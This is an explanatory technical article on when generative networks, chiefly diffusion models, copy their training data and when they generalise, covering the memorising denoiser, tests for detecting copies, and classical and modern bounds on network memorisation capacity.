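# Model capacity and memorisation in generative neural networks: when a network copies its training data and when it generalises

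## Why a generative network can end up copying its training data

A generative network is a neural network that learns from a training set of examples, such as photographs or passages of text, and then produces new examples of the same kind. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its parameters are the numbers in that chain that training adjusts. The image networks in studies of copying have from about a million to a few hundred million parameters. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as new examples that appear to come from the same underlying distribution as the old ones. This distribution is the rule, usually unknown, under which a picture of a face is likely and a grid of random pixels is unlikely.

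Sometimes a generative network reproduces its training examples instead of creating new ones. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on 1,000 and then 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. By their test, 92.2% of the images generated after training on 1,000 images were copies, and they found no copies after training on 50,000.

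Three quantities come up often in work on this difference: the number of training examples (n), the number of parameters (p), and the number of values in each example (d). A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 1,024.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Most research on copying concerns diffusion models, which many image generators use. The idea came from thermodynamics, and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) turned it into a method that made high-quality pictures. Each training step starts with a training image and a randomly chosen noise level. Every pixel has a random number added to it, drawn from a bell curve whose width is set by the noise level. The network processes the noisy image, and its parameters are adjusted slightly to bring its output closer to the noise that was added. This is repeated many thousands of times. Ho and colleagues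 used 1,000 noise levels, from almost no noise to enough to make the picture disappear.

Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the program subtracts a little of it (Ho and colleagues also add a little fresh noise), until none is left. Diffusion time t indexes the noise level and is unrelated to τ, which counts training steps.

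The cleanest notation comes from Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, who fitted several versions of the method into one framework. Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise at time t. A denoiser D(x; σ) takes a noisy input x and outputs an estimate of the clean example. (Estimating the clean example and estimating the noise amount to the same task, because the two add up to x.) The denoising loss is the average squared error over training examples y and random noise ε:

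L(D; σ) = average of ‖D(y + ε; σ) − y‖²

To generate, one lowers σ from a large value to zero and moves x according to

dx/dσ = (x − D(x; σ)) / σ

Whenever the noise level drops by one per cent, the sample moves one per cent of the way towards D, so D alone determines where the sample ends up.

### The function that minimises the loss

Suppose a network could represent any function whatever. Which D would give the lowest loss? Karras and colleagues derive the answer in an appendix, and the derivation is short. The loss adds up errors over every possible noisy input x, and the output at one x places no constraint on the output at another, so one can solve for each x separately. For a fixed x, the task is to choose a single output that minimises a weighted sum of squared distances to the training examples x₁, …, xₙ. The weight on xᵢ is the probability density of exactly the noise that would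 carry xᵢ to x. A weighted sum of squares is smallest at the weighted average, which gives

D(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The formula for the weights is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) call this function the memorising denoiser.

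Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, interpret each weight wᵢ as the probability, by Bayes' rule, that a given noisy image started from training example xᵢ. Under heavy noise, every example is about equally plausible, and D is close to the average of the whole training set. As the noise decreases, the original example becomes easier to identify. The σ² in the exponent turns a small difference in distance into a very large ratio of weights, and the nearest example gets nearly all the weight.

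From that moment D is constant at xᵢ, and solving the sampling equation shows that the distance from x to xᵢ shrinks in proportion to σ. At zero noise the distance is zero, so the sample is an exact copy of a training example. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, picture every training example pulling on the sample, and conclude that any novelty in practice must come from a failure to optimise the loss perfectly.

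Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the memorising denoiser recreates its training examples unless the number of examples, n, grows exponentially with the data dimension, d. Buchanan and colleagues argue that once n reaches about exp(d log d), the examples fill the space so densely that copying and generalising amount to the same thing. For d = 1,024, that value of n has more than 3,000 digits, which is too large to be practical.

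### A case with two training points

Suppose each example is a single number (d = 1), the training set is −1 and +1, and the real distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For these two training points, the softmax average simplifies to tanh(x/σ²). The best denoiser for the real distribution is x/(1 + σ²), a special case of a formula that Buchanan and colleagues give for mixtures of Gaussians.

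Suppose σ = 0.3 and the noisy value is x = 0.2, which lies 0.8 from +1 and 1.2 from −1. The squared distances differ by 0.8, and dividing by 2σ² = 0.18 gives 4.44, so the weight on +1 is e^4.44 ≈ 85 times the weight on −1. The memorising denoiser therefore outputs about 0.98, while the denoiser for the Gaussian outputs about 0.18.

With the memorising denoiser, the sample is at about 0.6 when σ has fallen to 0.15, and it reaches 1, a training point, when the noise reaches zero. With the Gaussian denoiser, it ends at about 0.19, which is a new number and a typical draw from the bell curve.

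The quantity (D − x)/σ² is the score, the direction in which noisy data become more probable. Computing it from the real distribution gives the true score, and computing it from only the n training examples gives the empirical score. Here the true score is about −0.18 and the empirical score about +8.6, so they point in opposite directions. At high noise the difference nearly disappears. For σ = 3 and x = 2, the two denoisers output 0.20 and 0.22.

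Dodson and colleagues found something similar in real networks. At high noise, their two networks and the exact memorising denoiser behaved much alike. They then swapped denoisers partway through generation. When the 50,000-image network replaced the copying network only at noise levels σ between 0.14 and 8.4, the copying rate fell from 92.2% to zero. The opposite swap raised the 50,000-image network's copying rate from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at higher or lower noise made almost no difference.

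Their network copied training images, evidently without having reached the minimum of its loss, which is the exact memorising denoiser. Given images from outside the training set with a little noise added, the exact memorising denoiser produced copies of training images nearly every time, while the trained network almost never did.

### Why an exact fit is harmless elsewhere

People who train classifiers have learned to worry less about fitting the training data too closely. In supervised learning, every training example comes with a correct answer, or label, and the network has to predict the labels of new inputs. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, recount how classical theory linked poor predictions on new inputs to a model's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Modern networks then turned out to fit even randomly assigned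 labels perfectly, yet still predict well when the labels were real.

That surprise led to two ideas. In double descent, as p grows, the error on new inputs falls, climbs to a peak near the size at which the network can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. In benign overfitting, a model fits its training answers exactly, including any wrong ones, and still predicts well.

Fitting n training examples fixes a network's output at those n inputs but not at any others. Infinitely many functions fit all n examples, and ordinary training of a large network tends to find a smooth one.

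The diffusion loss leaves no such freedom. Noise spreads each training example over the whole space, so the loss has a best output at every x, including x = 0.2, where no training point lies. Only one function attains the minimum, and sampling with it reproduces the training examples. A larger network therefore cannot reach the same minimum with a smoother function. The minimum is above zero because a noisy value can come from more than one training example. At x = 0.2, the noisy value came from −1 about once in 86 times, and no denoiser can avoid that error. Copying also defeats the purpose of a generator, whereas a classifier that has stored its training labels may still be excellent at classification.

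Dodson and colleagues note, however, that with many dimensions and little noise, the noisy versions of an example lie in a thin shell around it. The network is trained only in those shells and extrapolates elsewhere. The minimum is therefore unique in theory, but this constrains the network less in a finite training run, which probably explains why their copying network showed so little sign of copying at low noise.

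Marion and Wu also report a double descent in diffusion models. During training, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again. The pattern was the same whether they compared against training images or unseen ones, so they rule out the explanation for double descent in supervised learning and leave the cause unexplained.

### Language models

Language models use a different loss, but minimising it exactly also leads to copying. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the training text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, so lowering the loss raises the likelihood of the training text. The model generates text by repeatedly sampling a token from these probabilities and appending it. If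 the network has unlimited capacity and is given all the preceding text, the loss is lowest when each token's probability equals the frequency with which it followed that exact context in the training set. Most long passages occur only once, so the token that followed gets probability 1, and a model that starts with no prompt reproduces a training document. Unlike the diffusion loss, this loss does not constrain predictions for contexts that never occur in the training set, so the exact optimum is undefined for such prompts.

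### Borrowing the phase diagram

A phase diagram shows which state a substance is in under different conditions. For water, the axes are temperature and pressure, the regions are ice, liquid and vapour, and the lines mark where a small change turns one into another. The same kind of chart can be drawn for generative networks, with the number of training examples n and the number of parameters p as the axes. Each point shows whether a network of that size copies its training data when trained on that many examples. Networks tend to copy when they have few examples and many parameters, and to produce new samples when they have many examples. The line between these two regions is the memorisation boundary. Bonnaire and colleagues drew this chart for networks that generate faces and found that the boundary moved to larger n after longer training. Hunt and colleagues instead use the noise level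 and the size of the image patch that each pixel's estimate may draw on as the axes.

Unlike the freezing of water, a network's switch from memorising to generalising can be gradual. Water freezes sharply because a glass of it holds trillions of trillions of molecules, and in a small system the change is more gradual. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) solve a model in which the data are Gaussian and learning means computing the covariance of n samples. There the switch falls exactly at n = d, where d is the dimension of the data, as both grow large. They also trained real networks, with 6.7 to 83 million parameters, on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet photographs, and the switch was spread over more than a tenfold range of n. They reconcile the two results by supposing that a network stops memorising some parts of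 the data earlier than others.

So in finite networks the boundary is a band in which the same network produces both copies and new samples. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, also finds a third kind of output in this band, images that are absent from the training set but that the network generates repeatedly. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) shows how the band shifts with network size. Between 512 and 1,024 training examples, the share of novel samples rose from 34% to 100% for the smaller of two networks and from 17% to 84% for the larger. Part of this rise is an artefact of the method, because the training budget was fixed and smaller sets were therefore repeated many more times.

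### The argument from size

Put together, these facts suggest a simple explanation of why image generators make new images:

1. The exact minimum of the training loss copies the training set.
2. A large enough network reaches that minimum.
3. The networks people actually use do not copy.
4. So those networks are too small for the amount of data they have seen.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly describes networks copying their training data when they have many parameters relative to the amount of data, and shifting to generalising as they get smaller.

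Step 1 is a theorem, and step 3 is mostly right. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) stress that the exact empirical score does not represent real diffusion models, because it always memorises. But Bonnaire and colleagues note that two widely used image generators, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, sometimes copy images they trained on, and that the share they can copy is too large to ignore.

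Step 2 is the weak step. Buchanan and colleagues state it for a model that is both sufficiently powerful and perfectly optimised, and "large enough" leaves out the second condition. Marion and Wu argue that the networks in standard use can memorise, but that the training time before copying starts grows in proportion to n and becomes impractically long for large datasets. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, point to the network's design instead. They found that small changes to a popular design produced very different kinds of new image, many of them highly unrealistic.

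Without step 2 as written, the other premises show only that real networks do not reach the minimum. The cause could be too few parameters, too short a training run, or a design that steers the network towards some other function. The value of p alone does not determine what "too small" means, because a network's capacity, or how much it can store, must be measured separately.

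## What counts as memorising and what counts as generalising

Measuring how much a network can store requires a way to recognise a copy, and researchers use several that do not always agree. Marion and Wu distinguish two parts of generalising, novelty and fidelity. Novelty means that the samples are not copies of training examples, and fidelity means that they match the real distribution. A network generalises when it has both. A network that emits random noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that copies its training images has high fidelity, because every image it produces is a real photograph, but no novelty.

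Some generalisation scores measure only novelty. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, define theirs as the share of generated images that are not copies of training images. A network that generated only noise would get a perfect score. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, point out that all scores of this kind have this weakness.

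### Distance to the nearest training images

The most common test on image models uses pixel distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences at every pixel. Let r₁ be the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image and r₂ the distance to the second nearest. The generated image counts as a copy if r₁/r₂ is below 1/3. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, take this rule from earlier work by Yoon and colleagues and argue that the 1/3 threshold agrees with human judgements of what looks copied. Buchanan and colleagues use squared distances and a threshold of 1/9, which is the same test.

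Suppose the distances are 2 and 8. The ratio is 0.25, which is below 1/3, so the image is a copy (with squared distances, the ratio is 4/64, or about 0.06, which is below 1/9). If the distances are 2 and 5, the ratio is 0.4 and the image is not a copy (with squared distances, 4/25 is 0.16, which is above 1/9). The nearest training image is equally close in both cases, but it stands out from the others only in the first. Being close to a training image is therefore not enough to make an image a copy. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that many CIFAR-10 samples that are not copies are still a small pixel distance from several training images.

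The copy fraction is the share of generated samples that count as copies. Gu and colleagues generated 10,000 images per network, beyond which the copy fraction hardly varied between batches. Buchanan and colleagues used 50 per network in one of their main experiments, which gives a standard error of about seven percentage points when half the samples are copies. As *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, the copy fraction also does not measure how many different training images the network reproduces. A network that generates only one training image scores 100%, as does one that reproduces the whole training set.

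The one-third threshold is only a convention. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) counts an image as a copy when 1.82 r₁ is less than r₂, so the image at distances 2 and 5 is a copy. Some results in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) use a threshold of 0.1, under which the image at distances 2 and 8 counts as new. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) states that memorisation has no unique working definition, and reports the same trends at stricter thresholds of 1/6 and 1/12.

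### Similarity in a learned feature space

A photograph shifted sideways by two pixels looks the same, but its pixel distance from the original can be large. Some researchers therefore compare features, which are lists of numbers that a separate, pretrained network computes from each image. They usually use SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a network built to give an image and its edited copies similar lists. The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Marion and Wu, like Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, count a generated image as a copy if its similarity to any training image exceeds 0.6.

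That cut-off is again a choice, since pairs above 0.4 already look strongly alike, according to earlier work that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cite. Buchanan and colleagues object to the whole approach because, in their view, it replaces the question of what a copy is with another hard question, how one particular network's features relate to images.

### The gap between training and test loss

Copying also affects the loss, so researchers can look for it without generating images. They compute the denoising loss on the training images and on test images, which come from the same source but were not used in training. If the network relies on particular training images, its loss is lower on the training images than on the test images.

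The earlier example with training points −1 and +1 shows why. With σ = 0.3 and a noise sample of zero, the memorising denoiser outputs 1.00 for the training point +1 and the denoiser for the Gaussian outputs 0.92, so the memorising denoiser does better. For a test point at 0.2, the memorising denoiser does far worse, because it outputs almost +1 while the denoiser for the Gaussian outputs a value close to 0.2.

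Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained a network with 7.6 million parameters on sets of 1 to 100,000 face photographs. At every noise level, the test error was high with one photograph but matched the training error with 100,000.

A gap between training and test performance can open before a network starts copying. Bonnaire and colleagues found that it opened some time before copies appeared, because a network has to overfit a good deal before its samples match training images. Marion and Wu date the onset of memorisation from the opening of the gap, which gives an earlier date than waiting for copies. A network with no gap may still produce poor samples, since an untrained network does equally badly on both sets.

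### Two networks trained on disjoint halves

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also ran a more demanding comparison, in which they trained two networks on sets of faces with no image in common and started both from the same noise. With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the samples resembled a training image but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the training images.

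Copying cannot explain this agreement, because the networks had no training images in common. This test needs disjoint training sets. Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained on the same small dataset also agree, because they all reproduce the same images.

The networks could agree and still be wrong, as two networks that always output the same grey square would be. In statistics, variance is how much a result changes with the training set, and bias is the error that remains whatever the training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance. To assess bias they rely on the visual quality of the samples, which they concede does not guarantee that bias is low.

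A milder version of this may occur in practice. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that over much of the range of noise levels, a trained network's score is close to that of a single Gaussian fitted to the data. A Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance, which are nearly the same for two large sets from the same source, so part of the agreement may require very little learning. The agreement was incomplete, since from some starting noise the two networks diverged midway through generation and produced different faces.

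### Three hard cases

Near-duplicates in the training set can make the ratio test count a plain copy as new. If the network copies a photograph that appears there in two slightly different versions, the sample might lie at distances 2 and 2.1 from them, which gives a ratio of 0.95. For this reason, *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions* removes training images that lie within a pixel distance of 35 of each other before the test. The feature test avoids this problem because it uses only the best match. Duplicates do distort the loss gap if one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, because the network then has an unfair advantage on the test. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found duplicates for 3.25% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, and most of these duplicates were in the training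 set. Duplicates distort the comparison of disjoint sets in the same way, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues first removed images with a similarity above 0.95 to another image.

A network can also assemble an image from copied pieces. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on 100 bedroom photographs, the samples combined patches from the training images. Suppose a share f of an image's area comes from one training photograph and the rest from another, and that unrelated photographs differ by about the same amount everywhere. The squared distance to each source is then proportional to the area that does not match it, so the squared distance to the first photograph divided by that to the second is (1 − f)/f. The image counts as a copy only if this ratio is below 1/9, which requires f to be above 0.9. An image that is three quarters one photograph and one quarter another has an unsquared distance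 ratio of 0.58, above the threshold of 1/3, so it counts as new.

The feature test probably misses many such images too, because it compares whole pictures and a mosaic of small patches doesn't closely resemble any of its sources. The loss gap should reveal the problem, since the network removes noise better from patches it was trained on than from unseen ones. Comparing networks trained on disjoint sets should also reveal it, since their different patches produce different bedrooms. Kadkhodaie and colleagues treat the patchwork as a form of memorisation, but it would count as new under a definition of novelty that applies to whole images.

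The opposite error arises when the data are dense. Among a million passport photographs, a new face will have close lookalikes, so a fixed similarity cut-off may wrongly flag a generated face as a copy. The ratio test handles this case well because the nearest and second-nearest images are about equally close. Another remedy is to compare samples with real images that the network has not trained on. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) applies this to brain-scan measurements, dividing each sample's distance to the nearest training example by its distance to the nearest held-out example. If the network does not copy, and the two sets are equally large and similar in make-up, the nearer example should come from the training set about half the time. For two network designs, it did so in 49.8% and 50.0% of cases.

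An average of this kind can hide a few copies among thousands of samples. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) argues that comparing distances can detect memorisation overall but is a poor guide to individual examples. It instead proposes scoring each training example by how much the probability the model gives that example depends on whether it was in the training set.

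### Why FID does not reveal copying

The usual measure of fidelity is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image classifier called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers. FID is a distance between the mean and covariance of these numbers for the generated images and those for a reference set of real images, so a lower score is better.

One might hope to expose copying by computing FID against the training images and again against test images, and looking for a difference. Marion and Wu, who saw almost none in their own experiments, explain why with the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let G be the generated images, A the training set and B the test set. Then

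|D(G, A) − D(G, B)| ≤ D(A, B)

Here A is the training set, B is the test set, G is the set of generated samples, and D is the square root of FID. By the triangle inequality, D(G, A) and D(G, B) differ by at most D(A, B). A and B come from the same distribution, so D(A, B) is small if both sets are large, and the difference must then be small whatever G is. Even if the model copies its training data perfectly, so that G has the same mean and covariance as A, G is only D(A, B) away from the test set.

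Copying can improve a network's FID. Gu and colleagues computed FID against the training set. A network trained on 1,000 images scored 7.99, and 92% of its samples were copies. The same design trained on 2,000 images scored worse, at 14.41, and 61% of its samples were copies. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) therefore treats FID as a secondary measure.

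In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring two separate errors instead. They start two generators from the same noise and measure how far apart the resulting images are. A network's generalisation error is its distance from a generator that follows the real distribution, and its memorisation error is its distance from the exact memorising denoiser. The real distribution of photographs is unknown, so they treated the output of an already trained network as the real distribution and trained new networks on that output.

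### When copying and generalising become the same thing

The claim that copying and generalising merge at about n = exp(d log d) rests on the 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, with which Buchanan and colleagues compare distributions. If two distributions are two piles of sand, W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that the grains must travel, under the best plan, to turn one pile into the other. The comparison is between the real distribution and the one that gives equal weight to each of the n training examples, which is the distribution a perfect copier samples from. For mixtures of Gaussians that spread in all d directions, they use the bounds

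C₁ n^(−2/d) ≤ W₂ ≤ C₀ n^(−1/(2d))

where C₀ and C₁ are constants and the upper bound holds on average over training sets.

If n = exp(d log d), or dᵈ, the upper bound is C₀/√d, which shrinks to zero as d grows, so the copier's output becomes indistinguishable from the real distribution. If n is polynomial in d, say d² or d³, n^(−2/d) tends to 1 as d grows, so W₂ stays above a fixed constant and the copier remains distinguishable. For d = 1,024, n^(−2/d) is 0.979 with 50,000 examples and 0.960 with a billion, so 20,000 times as much data hardly changes the lower bound. However, photographs do not vary in all d directions, so the dimension that matters for them is probably smaller than the pixel count.

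Merger and Goldt give a local version of the argument, in which merging happens in some regions before others. Let q be the probability that a new real example falls within a certain radius of a given point. If nq is large, the point has many training neighbours, and the exact memorising denoiser blends them. If nq is far below one, there is usually no neighbour, and sampling collapses onto isolated training examples. In their networks trained on CIFAR-10, most copies were of isolated training images and most new samples fell in crowded regions, as the argument predicts. As a control, they made the same distance measurements on real test images.

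### Where to draw the line

A boundary on the phase diagram needs one more choice, which is the copy fraction at which a network counts as memorising. Gu and colleagues trained the same network design on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found these copy fractions:

| Training images (n) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy fraction | 92.1% | 60.9% | 34.6% | 17.1% | 9.0% |

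Buchanan and colleagues, who vary the size of the network instead, use three cut-offs. They say the switch to memorising starts when 10% of a network's outputs are copies and ends at 90%, and they count a network as memorising on average from 50%. Linear interpolation between the table's entries puts the boundary at n ≈ 1,070 for a 90% cut-off, about 2,400 for 50% and about 4,900 for 10%. The choice of cut-off therefore moves the boundary more than fourfold, about as far as Gu and colleagues moved it by making the network 2.5 times as wide.

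Gu and colleagues set the boundary at a copy fraction of 90% and say there is no principled way to choose the number. They use the highest copy fraction reached at any point in training, which can raise the boundary n but not lower it. Bonnaire and colleagues put the boundary at the smallest n that gives no copies, which would be somewhere above 5,000 for the networks in the table.

When Gu and colleagues repeated their comparisons with other cut-offs, the boundary moved, but wider networks and networks trained on smaller images still copied more. The evidence is therefore stronger for which way a factor moves the boundary than for where the boundary lies. Positions from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same test and cut-off.

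## What capacity and expressivity mean, and how much a network can store

"Capacity" can refer to four properties of a network. The parameter count, p, is the easiest to find and often the least informative. For example, a network that computes a·b·x has two parameters and one that computes c·x has one, but both can produce the same functions.

Expressivity is the set of functions a network can produce across all possible values of its parameters, or weights. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) calls this set representational capacity.

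Memorisation capacity is a numerical measure of expressivity. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) essentially defines it as the largest n for which the network can fit any n training examples, whatever their labels. An older measure, the VC dimension, is the largest n for which the network can fit every possible labelling of at least one set of n points. A network that can do this for every set of n points can do it for at least one, so its memorisation capacity never exceeds its VC dimension.

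Arpit and colleagues define the effective capacity of a network and its training procedure as the set of functions that the procedure reaches on at least one dataset. The same network therefore has a different effective capacity when trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) than when trained for 1,000. Expressed as a number, effective capacity is the size of the largest dataset that the procedure stores. It can't exceed what the network can express, but it can be much smaller.

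### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took image classifiers that worked well, replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, and trained again with the same settings. Random labels follow no pattern, so a network can only get them right by storing them. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters got every training label right, whether the labels were true or random. Its accuracy on test images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. The network also fit the training set when the images were replaced with random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

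The network that generalised and the network that memorised had the same parameter count and expressivity, so neither property explains the difference. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the effective capacity is also large, because ordinary training reached the random labelling. This counts against the explanation that training reaches only a small and simple part of what a network can express.

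Effective capacity still differs from expressivity. In the same study, AlexNet, with 1,387,786 parameters, learned 99.82% of the random labels. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training, does not change the parameter count or the expressivity, but with it the network failed to converge on random labels. It still fitted the true labels perfectly.

*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) mapped the network widths and training set sizes at which classifiers fit their training data perfectly. Attri and Guth trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, at eight widths and on between a sixteenth and all of CIFAR-10. The boundary of perfect fitting was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. With fixed training settings, the width needed to fit n images grew as about n^0.4 for random labels and as n^0.5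 to n^0.7 for random pixels. The number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, so the number needed grew as about n^0.8 for random labels and between n and n^1.4 for random pixels. True labels needed less width, which grew as n^0.2 to n^0.4.

The training settings also affected whether a network fit its data. When Attri and Guth raised the batch size (examples per training step) and the learning rate (step size) in proportion to the dataset, a network four times the standard width failed to fit random pixels within 100 epochs when trained on a quarter or more of CIFAR-10. With both settings fixed, the same network needed fewer epochs as the dataset grew. Arpit and colleagues had found that noisy data take more epochs as the dataset grows, so whether a larger dataset needs more or fewer epochs seems to depend on how the network is trained.

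Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d values each. The network uses d weights to reduce each example to a single number, which places the examples along a line. Its hidden layer has n ReLUs (rectified linear units), each of which outputs zero up to a threshold and rises linearly after it. One threshold is placed just before each example, so each unit affects only its own example and those to its right. The output weights can then be set from left to right, each giving its own example the right label without changing the output for earlier ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so this network would need 103,072 parameters to fit 50,000 random labels, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

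### Two patterns per weight

That construction uses about two weights per example, while the classical result for the perceptron, the simplest neural network, is two examples per weight.

A perceptron multiplies p inputs by p weights, adds up the results and answers yes if the sum is positive. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2ⁿ possible yes-or-no labellings of n points a perceptron can produce. If the points have no coincidental alignments, the number is

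2 × Σ (n − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to p − 1

Dividing this count by 2ⁿ gives the fraction of labellings the perceptron can fit, which equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than p heads. For n up to p, the fraction is 1, so the perceptron can fit every labelling. At n = 2p it is exactly one half, because 2p − 1 tosses give either fewer than p heads or fewer than p tails, and the two are equally likely. The drop around n = 2p gets sharper as p grows. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can fit about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points but only about 1.5% of the labellings of 2,100.

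The perceptron can store p examples whatever their labels, and 2p examples if the labels are typical random ones. Elizabeth Gardner derived the figure of two per weight in 1988 with a method from statistical physics. She calculated what share of all possible weight settings stores a given set of random patterns, and found that it shrinks to zero as the number of patterns approaches 2p. Her calculation also covers the case where the weighted sum must clear zero by a set margin. With a margin of one standard deviation of the sum, the capacity falls to about 0.52 patterns per weight.

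In *Generalization properties of the token perceptron*, Bocchi, Negri and colleagues (2026) extended this line of work to sequences of tokens. Each token is a list of m numbers, and each position in the sequence has its own m × m matrix of weights. For small margins, the number of random associations the model stores per position grows as m², in proportion to the number of weights.

### Counting bits

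Cover's count assumes weights of unlimited precision, but a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, b, often 16 or 32. Then p weights have 2^(pb) possible settings, and each setting gives one labelling of the n training examples. With C classes there are Cⁿ possible labellings. A network that can fit all of them needs at least as many settings as labellings, so

p × b ≥ n log₂ C

This bound holds for every architecture and training method. One million labels with ten classes carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits each, or 3.32 million bits in total. A network with 16-bit weights needs at least about 208,000 of them to store these labels, and a network with only 1,000 weights would need more than 3,300 bits per weight.

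In practice, networks store much less than the bound allows. The 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels amount to 166,000 bits, while the Inception network's weights take up about 53 million bits at 32 bits each. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) measured only about two stored bits per parameter.

### Storing n labels in about √n weights

A single weight can encode a whole dataset if it can have any number of digits. For example, take a function that outputs yes when sin(ωx) is positive and no otherwise, with ω as its only parameter. To label the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as no, yes and no, we can set ω = 1011π. Then ωx is 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative. The first three digits of 1011 encode the labels, with 1 for no and 0 for yes. Any n labels can be encoded in the same way by multiplying π by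 a number with n + 1 digits, so the VC dimension is infinite. However, no ω labels the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 as yes, yes, no and yes, so the memorisation capacity is below four.

ReLU networks can do something similar for almost any dataset. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that about √n weights are enough to memorise n examples, up to logarithmic factors. Nothing much smaller can work, because a ReLU network with p weights has a VC dimension of order p² at most. Their network does the following:

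1. It collapses each example to a single number, scaled so that any two examples are at least 2 apart. The whole-number parts are then all different.
2. It treats the sorted examples as about √n groups of about √n each. For every group, the weights contain one long integer u, which lists the whole-number parts of the group's examples one after another, and another integer w, which lists their labels in the same order. The network finds the group of the current input and passes on its u and w.
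3. It reads u one entry at a time. When an entry matches the input, the network outputs the entry at the same place in w.

For example, a group of inputs 3, 8 and 12 with the labels 7, 2 and 5 has u = 030812 and w = 725. The input 8 matches the second entry of u, so the output is the second digit of w, which is 2. To read the digits, the network repeatedly applies a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each application exposes one more binary digit and takes only a few ReLUs. The network reads the digits layer by layer, so it is only 12 units wide but roughly √n layers deep.

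One million examples with ten possible labels form about 4,500 groups of 224. Each w has about 900 binary digits, and each u is longer. Rounding a w to 16 bits would preserve the labels of at most four examples. Vardi and colleagues proved that any network that memorises n examples with n^(1−ε) weights, for ε between 0 and ½, needs about n^ε bits in each weight. Their construction uses fewer weights by storing more information in the digits of each, and they acknowledge that such weights are hard to implement on real machines.

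Their result also assumes that the examples are at least some distance δ apart, though the number of weights needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) cites the earlier result that, without this assumption, a network needs at least (n − 1)/2 weights.

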